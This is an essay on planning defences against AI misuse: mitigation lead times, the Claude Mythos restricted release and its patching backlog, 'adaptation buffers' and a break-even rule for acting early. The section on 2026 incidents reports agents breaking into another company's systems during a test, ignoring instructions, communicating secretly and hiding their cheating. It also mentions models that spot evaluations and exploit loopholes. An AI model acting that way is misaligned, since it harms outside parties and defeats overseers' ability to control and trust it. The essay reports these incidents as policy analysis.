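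The Covid-19 pandemic gives a rough idea of how long biological preparations take. In early 2020 the manufacturer 3M doubled its output of N95 respirators in about two months, using spare capacity it had kept for emergencies, and expected to need about another year to double it again. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national system for detecting the virus in wastewater in September 2020 and began publishing its data 17 months later, in February 2022. A system that can detect an unknown pathogen would probably take longer, because this one looked for a virus that scientists had already identified.

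Screening means that companies that make DNA to order check their customers and the sequences they order. President Biden ordered rules for screening in October 2023, and officials published them in April 2024. The rules were due to bind federally funded buyers in April 2025, 18 months after the order, and didn't cover privately funded buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rules, so a lead time can also start over.

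| Mitigation | Planning lead time | Latest start with a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Patching well-staffed software | 3 months | 4 months after the capability |
| DNA synthesis screening | 18 months | 11 months before |
| Pathogen surveillance | 18 months | 11 months before |
| Stockpile of protective equipment | 24 months | 17 months before |
| Top-level model security (SL5) | 24–36 months | 24–36 months before |

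These lead times are judgements, and the stockpile estimate is the least certain because it depends on how many masks the ministry wants. The security lead time is based on the SL5 Task Force's aim, set in 2026, of making SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The access lag gives no extra time for security, because the weights have to be protected from the day they exist, which may be months before the release.

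Seven months is a cautious lag for the biological measures, because a terrorist group would need to do laboratory work as well as get advice from a model. If that work took two years, a ministry worried only about such groups could start stockpiling seven months after the capability appeared.

### Claude Mythos as a test

Project Glasswing was an attempt to use an access lag. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The plan was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers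 had a comparable model.

The model was also unusually good at hacking in outside tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and puts the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

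Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. Discoveries rose steeply after the launch, but so did spending on the search. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already run several AI scanners over their code, and Mythos found one more flaw, of low severity. If older models could have found most of the other flaws Mythos found, defenders could have started looking for them before April.

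The jump left anyone who had planned by the trend with seven fewer months to prepare. They would have expected this level of skill in November 2026 and, given a seven-month lag and three months of patching, would have aimed to start the work by March 2027. The real deadline was August 2026. A cautious planner can allow for another jump of this size by assuming the capability will arrive seven months ahead of the trend.

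The restricted release gave defenders more time against some attackers than others. Defenders had less than a month before contractors used Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026.

A criminal gang would have to wait for an open-weight model and then build its tools. With the central lag of nine months, the weights would arrive in October 2026 and the gang would be ready in January 2027. But if open models only kept up their usual pace, they would also have to make up the seven-month jump, so the weights would arrive in May 2027 and the gang would be ready in August. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) estimated that many other companies would have models of this class within six to 12 months, which means between December 2026 and June 2027.

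The wait was shorter on one task. Mythos Preview needed about $2,000 to turn a recently disclosed flaw in Firefox or Windows into a working attack, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*. GLM-5.3, whose weights became public in August, built a Firefox attack for about $1,000. One task can't show that the two models are equal overall, but a gang that wants to attack browsers may not need a model that matches Mythos Preview on other tasks.

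Some defenders also had less than the whole period. In June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations, which started eight weeks after the first group. They included companies in power, water and healthcare, sectors that had been poorly represented until then.

### How much protection the time bought

Companies that own their code and employ people to maintain it fixed many flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available model. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but nobody has published how many the partners fixed.

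Patching went much worse in open-source software. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record of the flaws its models had found there, as of 2 November. It counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). For the same date, Anthropic (2026) gives 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, across 680 projects. The counts differ because VulnCheck included only entries with the status "fixed", whereas Anthropic includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's figure is the better measure of protection, and it still means that only about one in eight reported flaws had a patch after seven months.

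In mid-June the same dashboard had listed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches. Since then, about 700 new reports had come in each month while maintainers patched roughly 110, and the number of unpatched flaws had tripled to about 4,460. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. Some of the backlog isn't dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, and curl's lead developer found that 19 of 34 he examined weren't vulnerabilities.

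A three-month lead time for a single flaw is therefore a poor guide to planning for a programme that finds flaws faster than people can repair them. Several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. More staff, or fewer and better reports, would have helped them more than a longer access lag. Cornelißen runs a small scanning project that checks every finding before reporting it, and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

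VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also questions whether there was much danger. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. In an August interview with Open Source Security (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity said that the number of exploited flaws wasn't growing from year to year, although far more flaws were being recorded. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, but these counts don't depend on its opinion of Glasswing.

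Low exploitation during the access lag is hard to interpret. Most attackers didn't yet have a model like Mythos, so exploitation would have been low whether Glasswing had worked or the danger had been exaggerated. Exploitation rates will be more informative once most attackers have such a model.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so VulnCheck is less justified in treating the record's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first. Other evidence does support the worry about rediscovery. From January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90, because it no longer believes that independent rediscovery is unlikely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) adds that Google's Project Zero will move from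 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. A plan that allows three months for patching is therefore likely to become too generous.

Patches also have to reach users. Anthropic warns that a released fix may not be widely installed, and attackers can study the fix to find the flaw. With AI, they can do this within hours. A hospital that installs updates once a quarter may be in more danger just after a patch is released than before.

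On this evidence, the restricted release usefully protected large software companies and customers who update quickly, but did little to protect people who depend on volunteer-run projects. Leicht and Phillips-Robins' few weeks may have been enough for Mozilla, but seven months weren't enough for most of the 680 projects. Rosen and Covino had similarly argued in May that limiting access helps only if agencies and companies share information quickly enough for defenders to patch.

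### Adaptation buffers

In spring 2025, Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* made the general case for using the lag. She accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe, but argues that governments should not try to keep dangerous models out of their hands indefinitely. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper over time. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming laptop a couple of years later.

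She compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective.

Toner instead proposes treating the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued for reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion, because diffusion gets harder to limit as the number of developers grows. Rescorla (2026) takes a similar position, based on computer security, in *What policy makers need to know about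 AI safety and security*. He thinks nobody can practically stop sophisticated users from misusing models, so policy must deal with the effects.

The buffer can begin before the capability exists if someone can forecast it clearly. Its length is then the warning time plus the access lag. A mitigation arrives in time if its lead time is no longer than this buffer. With a seven-month lag, the stockpile, which has a 24-month lead time, needs 17 months' warning. Mythos came seven months ahead of its trend, so defenders had little warning of that ability and had to rely almost entirely on the lag.

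Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends, with developers delaying open releases of new capabilities and evaluators getting better at forecasting those capabilities. Three months gained either way would have the same effect on when preparation has to start. However, a delay burdens everyone who would have used the model lawfully. Forecasting is less burdensome, but the forecast may be wrong.

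She lists several ways the approach could fail. AI may advance so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, or defences such as better security for power and water companies may prove too hard to put in place. Someone may also discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Attackers would already have the weights, so the access lag would be zero.

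Toner also excludes loss of control from her argument. If a model itself causes the harm, there is no delay while attackers gain access, so the defences must work when the developer first runs the model.

For biology, she thought the buffer had already begun. OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats, and she considered that forecast clear enough to start work. A 24-month stockpiling programme begun then would finish in spring 2027. A government that followed her advice would have had to pay for the programme based on a company's own tests, before anyone had shown that a novice could create such a threat.

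## Deciding whether to act before the evidence arrives

A government that took Toner's advice in spring 2025 will have wasted much of the money it spent on masks if no novice ever builds a pathogen with a chatbot's help. But if it had waited for proof and a novice did build one, it would have to order masks during the outbreak.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, describes both sides of this evidence dilemma but doesn't say which mistake is worse. Other writers take sides, and much of their disagreement is about a few quantities that a planner can at least write down.

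### The case for acting early

A very large possible loss is a reason for a government to act now if the defence takes longer to build than the warning is likely to last. Otherwise, it shows only that the government should act at some point. The condition for acting now holds for a mask stockpile but usually not for a software patch.

Some chances to act also disappear while governments wait for evidence. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later decided they had to. It rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult to reverse and four as reversible. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.

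Releasing a dangerous model's weights is one of the five. Training such a model at all is another, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves more during the run.

Better algorithms are just as hard to reverse. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years at the slow end, and fewer than 30 in two years at the fast end. Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips, but they have little chance of finding every room with 30. Barnett adds that nobody can know in advance where the point of no return is, so governments may learn of it only after passing it.

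Early choices can also become hard to change without any single irreversible event. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) use the internet as an example in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested. The internet's designers expected a small group of trusted users. Researchers were writing about weak computer security by the mid-1970s, yet in 1988 a student's experimental program spread to 5–10% of connected machines within a day. The weaknesses remained after that incident because too much already depended on the original design.

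Planners can safely wait for evidence only if it reliably arrives before harm. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that it often doesn't. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings. The available evidence is also skewed, because AI companies decide what to publish and researchers tend to study what is easy to measure. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in early 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes.

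Testing has become harder since then. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until customers have the model.

Casper and colleagues are also suspicious of some calls for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies asked for further research long after they had reason to act, and five of the 17 people who signed a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had business ties that it didn't disclose. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because tobacco companies hid what they knew about cancer, whereas some of the loudest warnings about AI come from the companies that build it. Knowing why somebody wants a delay also doesn't settle whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

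### The case for waiting

Sceptics can accept that the losses might be enormous and still prefer to wait, because a government that waits finds out what it needs to build.

Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants lawmakers to keep to existing rules until they understand how the risks of AI differ from those of other computer systems. This difference, called the marginal risk, can be small even when the total risk is large. For example, a terrorist who can already find a recipe with a search engine gains little from a chatbot that repeats it.

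Early measures can also target the wrong danger. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for AI, but they object that the precautionary principle gives little guidance about what to regulate, because it starts from ignorance of the risk. They add that strict rules may drive developers to countries with weaker ones and delay the benefits of AI. Such losses can be as permanent as a release of weights. If a rule delays a useful drug by two years, repealing the rule later cannot help the patients who died in the meantime.

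A government also can't prepare for everything. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, although it could wipe out humanity. Anyone who wants public money to defend against a danger has to show why it should take priority over other dangers.

### A break-even rule

Let p be the chance that the risk is real, L the loss if it is, and C the cost of preparing. Let r_now be the share of the loss that preparation prevents if it starts today, and r_late the share it prevents if it starts after we know whether the risk is real.

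Suppose that waiting would reveal the truth, and that a government that learned the worst would then spend the same C with less effect. If the risk is real, starting early saves L × (r_now − r_late). If it isn't, starting early wastes C. Preparing now is therefore the better bet when

p × L × (r_now − r_late) > (1 − p) × C

The two sides are equal when p = C / (C + L × (r_now − r_late)), which is the threshold.

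Preparing for a possible $100 billion loss might cost $1 billion whether it starts now or late, and prevent 20% of the loss if it starts now but 5% if it starts late. Starting now would then save $15 billion if the risk is real and waste $1 billion if it isn't, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the risk is real exceeds 1/16, or 6.25%. Barnett's disappearing options enter the calculation through the 5% figure, which might describe a measure that would still prevent 15% of the loss but has only a one-in-three chance of being available by then.

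| Change to the example | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| None | 6.25% |
| The truth comes out only with the harm, too late to prepare | 5% |
| Late preparation works almost as well (18%) | 33% |
| Early preparation is poorly aimed and prevents only 10% | 17% |
| Preparation also does $1 billion of harm | 12% |
| Preparation also does $4 billion of harm | 25% |
| The loss is $10 trillion | 0.07% |

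The third row roughly describes a company that can patch its software in a few weeks. It loses little by waiting, so it needs a strong reason to spend early. In the second row, the possibility that no warning will come lowers the threshold only from 6.25% to 5%, because late preparation achieved so little anyway. This result is more surprising, since people who favour early action put great weight on that possibility.

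C includes any harm the preparation does. If a new laboratory for studying dangerous pathogens has a 1% chance of leaking one and causing a $100 billion outbreak, that risk adds $1 billion to the expected cost and nearly doubles the threshold. A restriction that deprives people of $4 billion in useful AI services quadruples the original threshold.

Preparation can also hinder itself, as when Anthropic sent volunteer programmers more reports of flaws than they could handle. Such problems lower r_now. If early action would prevent less harm than late action because nobody yet knows what to build, no probability is high enough to justify acting early. This is the sceptics' best argument, and it is much stronger against detailed regulation than against masks, which work in roughly the same way whatever the pathogen.

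Half of the mask stockpile might be worth buying for ordinary pandemics alone. In that case, only $500 million would be wasted if the AI risk turns out to be imaginary, and the threshold falls to about 3%.

The rule treats a loss of $100 billion as exactly a hundred times as bad as a loss of $1 billion. A country that couldn't recover from the larger loss should use a lower probability threshold, for the same reason that people pay more for home insurance than they can expect to get back in claims. The last row of the table, where the loss is $10 trillion, shows a more serious difficulty. A planner who follows the rule will prepare for any danger with a chance of more than about one in 1,500, so the decision depends on whether somebody can tell a chance of one in a thousand from one in a million.

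### The MIT panel's probabilities

The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, well above the 6.25% threshold. The highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities (95% interval: 17% to 26%) and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. MIT argues that under most established risk management frameworks, even a 10% chance over five years would be "intolerable" and require action.

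A health ministry can't use 21% as p in the formula, because the weapons category covers everything from a lone hacker to a state's autonomous weapons, and a stockpile of masks helps with very little of that. The survey had no question about how much of the category's probability comes from pandemics. If that share were a third, the ministry's p would be 7%, barely over the threshold.

The averages may also be too high. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and people often specialise in what worries them. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than superforecasters do, and they describe the results as a summary of expert belief. The averages also hide wide disagreement about how likely the very worst outcomes were,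 although the experts largely agreed that the typical harm would be substantial.

Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. But they defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, while the MIT panel's threshold was one million, so the gap between their estimates is weaker evidence that the panel exaggerated than it looks. The panel's estimates may even be too low, because the last round of the survey took place in November 2025, before a year of very fast progress in AI.

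The panel's answers also contain a hint about r. When the experts imagined that governments and companies took "pragmatic" measures, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. Taken literally, such measures would prevent nearly half of the catastrophes, more than twice the 20% in the example. But each expert could imagine a different set of measures, and the larger risks could fall further. The survey also left out the cost of the measures, so it can't be used to estimate C.

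### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not act on anyone's estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI, because no forecaster can justify one. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI to be used this way. Nobody has a model of technology and politics comparable to the one astronomers use to estimate the risk from large asteroids, which is based on physics and the record of thousands of small impacts.

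That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

A forecaster's good track record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it faithfully, while the other never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. A judge would need about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring method, and about a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the honest forecaster would score better. So in practice, a judge couldn't detect a habit of overstating very rare dangers. The threshold in the table's $10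 trillion row falls in this range of very low probabilities.

They also raise an objection that better forecasting wouldn't remove. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is restrictions on open models, since the people who lose out can fairly ask for a stronger justification than a guess.

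The first part of this critique is weaker for the catastrophes that most planners have in mind, because pandemics and cyberattacks have happened many times and only AI's contribution to them is new. A government that refuses to use probabilities still assumes one implicitly. If it accepts the other figures in the example but doesn't buy the masks, it is acting as if p is below 6.25%.

The objection about freedom still holds despite this reply. A ban on releasing weights forbids a great deal, whereas buying masks only uses taxpayers' money. It is reasonable to demand firmer evidence for the ban, even if the formula gives the same threshold for both.

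*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that the difficulty in estimating AI risk begins before anyone assigns probabilities, because nobody can list the events that need them. Doctors testing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often the drug causes it. With AI, some of the worst possibilities may not have occurred to anyone.

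Carpenter and colleagues take their remedy from terrorism insurance. American insurers have had to estimate what they would lose if a car bomb scattered radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. Carpenter and colleagues want one team to write AI scenarios in that much detail and a separate team of underwriters to repeatedly estimate their likelihood and cost. They expect this to curb both complacency and excessive pessimism. Keeping the teams apart seems wise, because people tend to find a vivid story more likely than a vague one, and writers may find their own scenarios too convincing.

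### Asking about evidence as well as odds

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) would still ask experts for probabilities, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

Lohn explains the difference with a die. You have seen three of its six faces, and one has a star and two are blank. You know of one star among six faces, so the evidence supports rolling a star to the degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. The three unseen faces could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is your ignorance. If you gave a single probability, you might say 1/3, going by the faces you have seen, but that number doesn't show the gap.

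Lohn cites a study in which worried experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 25% and sceptics put it at 0.1%. Experts can give the same estimate with very different amounts of evidence. One might arrive at 25% from strong evidence on both sides, with a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe and three-quarters against. Another might have almost no evidence, but weigh it in the same proportion. The second expert could learn a great deal from another year of research, while the first would probably learn little. Since the main reason to wait is to learn more, a minister needs to know how much evidence an expert's estimate is based on.

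Lohn doesn't claim that his numbers would be more accurate. Analysts have had less practice with them, and the rules for combining them can give strange results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If each instead assigns the rest to safety, the most widely used rule gives about 4%. Choosing between those readings requires the experts to guess how much they don't know.

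A government can still use Belief and Plausibility with the break-even rule as a rough guide. There is a good case for preparing if Belief is above 6.25%, but not if Plausibility is below that threshold. For many AI risks, Belief will be below the threshold and Plausibility above it, which favours cheap or reversible measures and makes research into the risk more valuable.

### What the incidents of 2026 settle

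Since most of these estimates were made, AI agents have broken into real organisations' computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Two writers gave a sceptical account of the episode that November in the journal of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that has spent years disputing predictions of ecological catastrophe.

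The two writers accept that the agents ignored instructions, communicated secretly on message boards and covered up their cheating. But they trace all of this to training, which had rewarded cheating whenever nobody caught it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, kept them in a poorly secured test environment and switched off its usual safeguards. This account fits METR's finding that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI would score the test. The writers compare such episodes to test flights, which push a prototype to the point of failure so that engineers can fix it. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in released models with reasonable safeguards.

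This is a plausible explanation of why the agents behaved as they did, but it is less reassuring about the consequences. Test pilots fly prototypes away from cities so that a crash is less likely to hurt bystanders, whereas this test caused damage at another company.

The critics accept that software can do terrible damage without any will of its own. They think the debate has paid far too much attention to extinction and too little to what criminals and governments might do with AI. They mention a 2025 RAND study that ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction because the world has too few warheads, even though such a war could kill hundreds of millions of people. The critics and the planners mostly agree on this point, since a health ministry's job is to prevent a million deaths whether or not humanity would survive them.

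How much the incidents should change a planner's mind depends on how much more likely they are in a world where loss of control could become catastrophic than in one where it could not. If a planner starts with p at 4% and such break-ins are twice as likely in the first world, p rises to about 8% and crosses the threshold. If careless testing would cause them almost as often in either world, for a ratio of only 1.2, p stays just under 5%. The two writers are in effect arguing for a ratio near one, while people who call the break-in a warning think it is much higher.

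AI agents have now broken into outside systems, so nobody can dismiss that risk as hypothetical. But the incidents provide little evidence of how large a loss such agents could cause, and almost no evidence about biological risks. They also don't settle when to act. Sceptics can point out that a warning came well before any catastrophe, while their opponents can answer that it came only because the harm had already reached outsiders.

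### A precaution that Anthropic took

Anthropic had to make this kind of decision about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In February it had seen a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them. When it tested Claude Opus 4, it could neither show nor rule out that the model could help to this degree, so it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards and called the step precautionary and provisional. Bengio and colleagues report that several other companies added safeguards to their models that year for the same reason.

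Anthropic reversed the usual burden of proof by acting because danger remained plausible, without waiting for strong evidence of it. In Lohn's terms, it based its decision on Plausibility rather than Belief.

That was easier for Anthropic than it would be for a government. The extra filters covered a narrow set of topics, so most customers lost little, and the company could remove them if later tests showed that the model was safe. It also had three months' notice. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection hardly applies, because they expressly exempt companies and other private decision-makers. A government that banned everything it couldn't prove safe would place far heavier burdens on people who had never agreed to them.

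It is hard to say how much protection the step provided. No one has traced an attack to Claude Opus 4, but there might have been none even without the filters. Open models tend to catch up within months, so filters on one closed model can only delay access to unfiltered advice of the same quality.

### Four positions on what to do in the meantime

Barnett holds the most precautionary of the main positions. He thinks governments should act before they have clear signals, because those may come after the last chance to act. He wants governments to be able to impose a halt, though he isn't asking for one now. That ability requires knowing where AI chips are and keeping chip production among a few producers. He describes the present burden as relatively small, though he would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting computing power instead.

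The US government took a very different view in July 2024, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reviewed open-weight models. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised monitoring the risks first and restricting models only if the evidence warranted it. That is a sensible way to use the time if somebody does the monitoring. But President Biden had requested the review in an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A month later, Casper and colleagues warned that a proposed rule requiring companies to report on their models and computing power might be permanently stalled.

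In their California report, Bommasani and colleagues recommend policies that produce evidence, such as public disclosure, independent testing and incident reporting. They also count simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, and remark that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause extensive harm. They want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk AI adds beyond that of older technology such as search engines.

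If each new model is compared only with the one before it, ten releases could each raise a risk by 5% without alarming anyone, yet together they would raise it by 63%. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline such as a search engine shows the total increase.

Casper and colleagues criticise some of the people in this camp but arrive at similar measures. They distinguish between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, and process regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is procedural. They argue that ignorance about AI can be a fair reason to postpone substantive regulation but is a reason to introduce process regulation sooner, because process regulation supplies the missing information. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of 15 such process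 measures as of February 2025, and Britain only one.

Developers may object that whatever they disclose could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that it could, but answer that lawmakers would then be acting on evidence, which is what the sceptics asked for.

Winter and Bullock call their position radical optionality. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and build the government's ability to regulate well in the future by giving it expert staff, adaptable legal powers, and access to information about frontier models. They assume that the benefits of AI will probably outweigh its risks and that institutions take a long time to build. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on AI companies would be negligible.

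They go too far when they conclude that virtually anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth its cost. Budgets are limited, and a government should delay any measure that would work just as well if started later. The basic idea is sounder. Suppose a government in the earlier example can pay $100 million now for the right to prepare faster later, so that late preparation prevents 15% of the loss instead of 5%. Buying that option is better than waiting if p is above 1%, and preparing in full today is better still only if p is above 15%. The option is therefore the best of the three choices when p is between 1% and 15%, the range where much of the disagreement about AI lies.

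The $100 million has to shorten the later work. A contract that reserves part of a factory's output would do that for masks. A new office of experts would do it for regulation, but it would not shorten the ministry's 24-month wait for equipment.

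## Choosing mitigations that hold up if an assumption fails

Any of the three assumptions could be wrong, so a planner needs to know which of them each measure depends on. A mask protects a nurse from a virus whether someone made it with a stolen model, made it with an open model, or it arose naturally. But a heavily guarded data centre does not stop hackers who can download an equally good model for free.

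Mitigations can delay hostile actors' access to a capability, reduce the harm those actors do once they have it, or help a government respond to whatever happens.

### Delaying access

Refusal training, filters and account monitoring work only while the developer controls all access to a model. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that developers who use all these tools can, without great difficulty, make a model very secure, though not perfectly secure. He expects a major AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed one whose developer neglected some of these safeguards.

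Developers need model security to keep that control. Spending more on security makes sense if capable thieves want the weights and can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

Staged release means giving a new model to defenders before everyone else, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. It helps only while AI keeps improving, because defenders gain nothing from a head start on abilities that attackers already have. It also does little against a thief who copied the model before its release.

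Chip controls limit who can train or run the largest models. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. A chip could also detect which country it is in by timing signals from several known places, and switch off if it had been smuggled abroad.

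These controls assume that dangerous work takes a lot of specialised chips. That is truer of training a frontier model than of running one from last year, and it becomes less true as algorithms improve.

### Reducing the harm

Patching removes the flaws that an attacker's model would exploit. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended a three-year national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The Institute also wants AI to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors. Translation would remove whole classes of flaws at once, so it could help maintainers who can't keep up with reports of individual flaws.

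The Institute estimated that Chinese organisations would have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026, about four months after the estimate. A three-year programme can't be ready in time for that model, but it could be ready for later ones.

Biological defences work at different stages of an attack. Screening makes it harder to buy the DNA of a dangerous pathogen, though it won't stop a state that can make its own. Surveillance helps detect outbreaks sooner. The Institute wants the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and can reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Stockpiles protect people while manufacturers make more supplies. The Institute also proposes paying to keep some factories running at a low level so that they could quickly start producing drugs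 and vaccines for a new disease.

None of these defences depends on how an attacker got his model. Surveillance and masks don't even depend on there being an attacker.

### Building the ability to respond

A reporting duty lets officials know that something has gone wrong, but to respond they also need technical staff who can judge how serious it is, legal authority to act, and an emergency plan with assigned roles. A government with only some of these may learn of a rogue AI agent within hours and still take a week to decide whether it can order a cloud provider to shut the agent down.

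These measures prevent little harm by themselves, but they are useful in the widest range of futures. They also give some protection against loss of control.

### What pays off when an assumption fails

In the table, the innovation assumption fails if AI stalls near its present level. The diffusion assumption fails if hostile actors get no new capabilities from open models or rival developers, although they keep the open models they already have. The theft assumption fails if no capable thief tries to take the weights. It does not fail if a company's security defeats a thief, because the security then did what the company paid for.

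| Innovation | Diffusion | Theft | Model security | Staged release | Chip controls | Patching and biological defences | Reporting, staff and plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | Holds | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Holds | Holds | Fails | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Holds | Fails | Holds | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Holds | Fails | Fails | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
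| Fails | Holds | Holds | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fails | Holds | Fails | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fails | Fails | Holds | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The marks are judgements. They count only protection from hostile actors, except in the last column, which also covers loss of control.

Suppose that innovation stalls in December 2026 while diffusion and theft continue (the fifth row). Open models are about six months behind in hacking, so by June 2027 anyone could download a model that matches the best closed one. A company that had started work on SL5, the top security level, would finish in 2028 at the earliest, by which time its weights would no longer be worth stealing. Patching would work unusually well, because a model that has stopped improving can find only a limited number of flaws, and defenders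 would eventually fix most of them.

If innovation continues (the first row), open models never quite catch up. At the central rate, a model six months ahead of them can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as they can, so its weights are still worth protecting.

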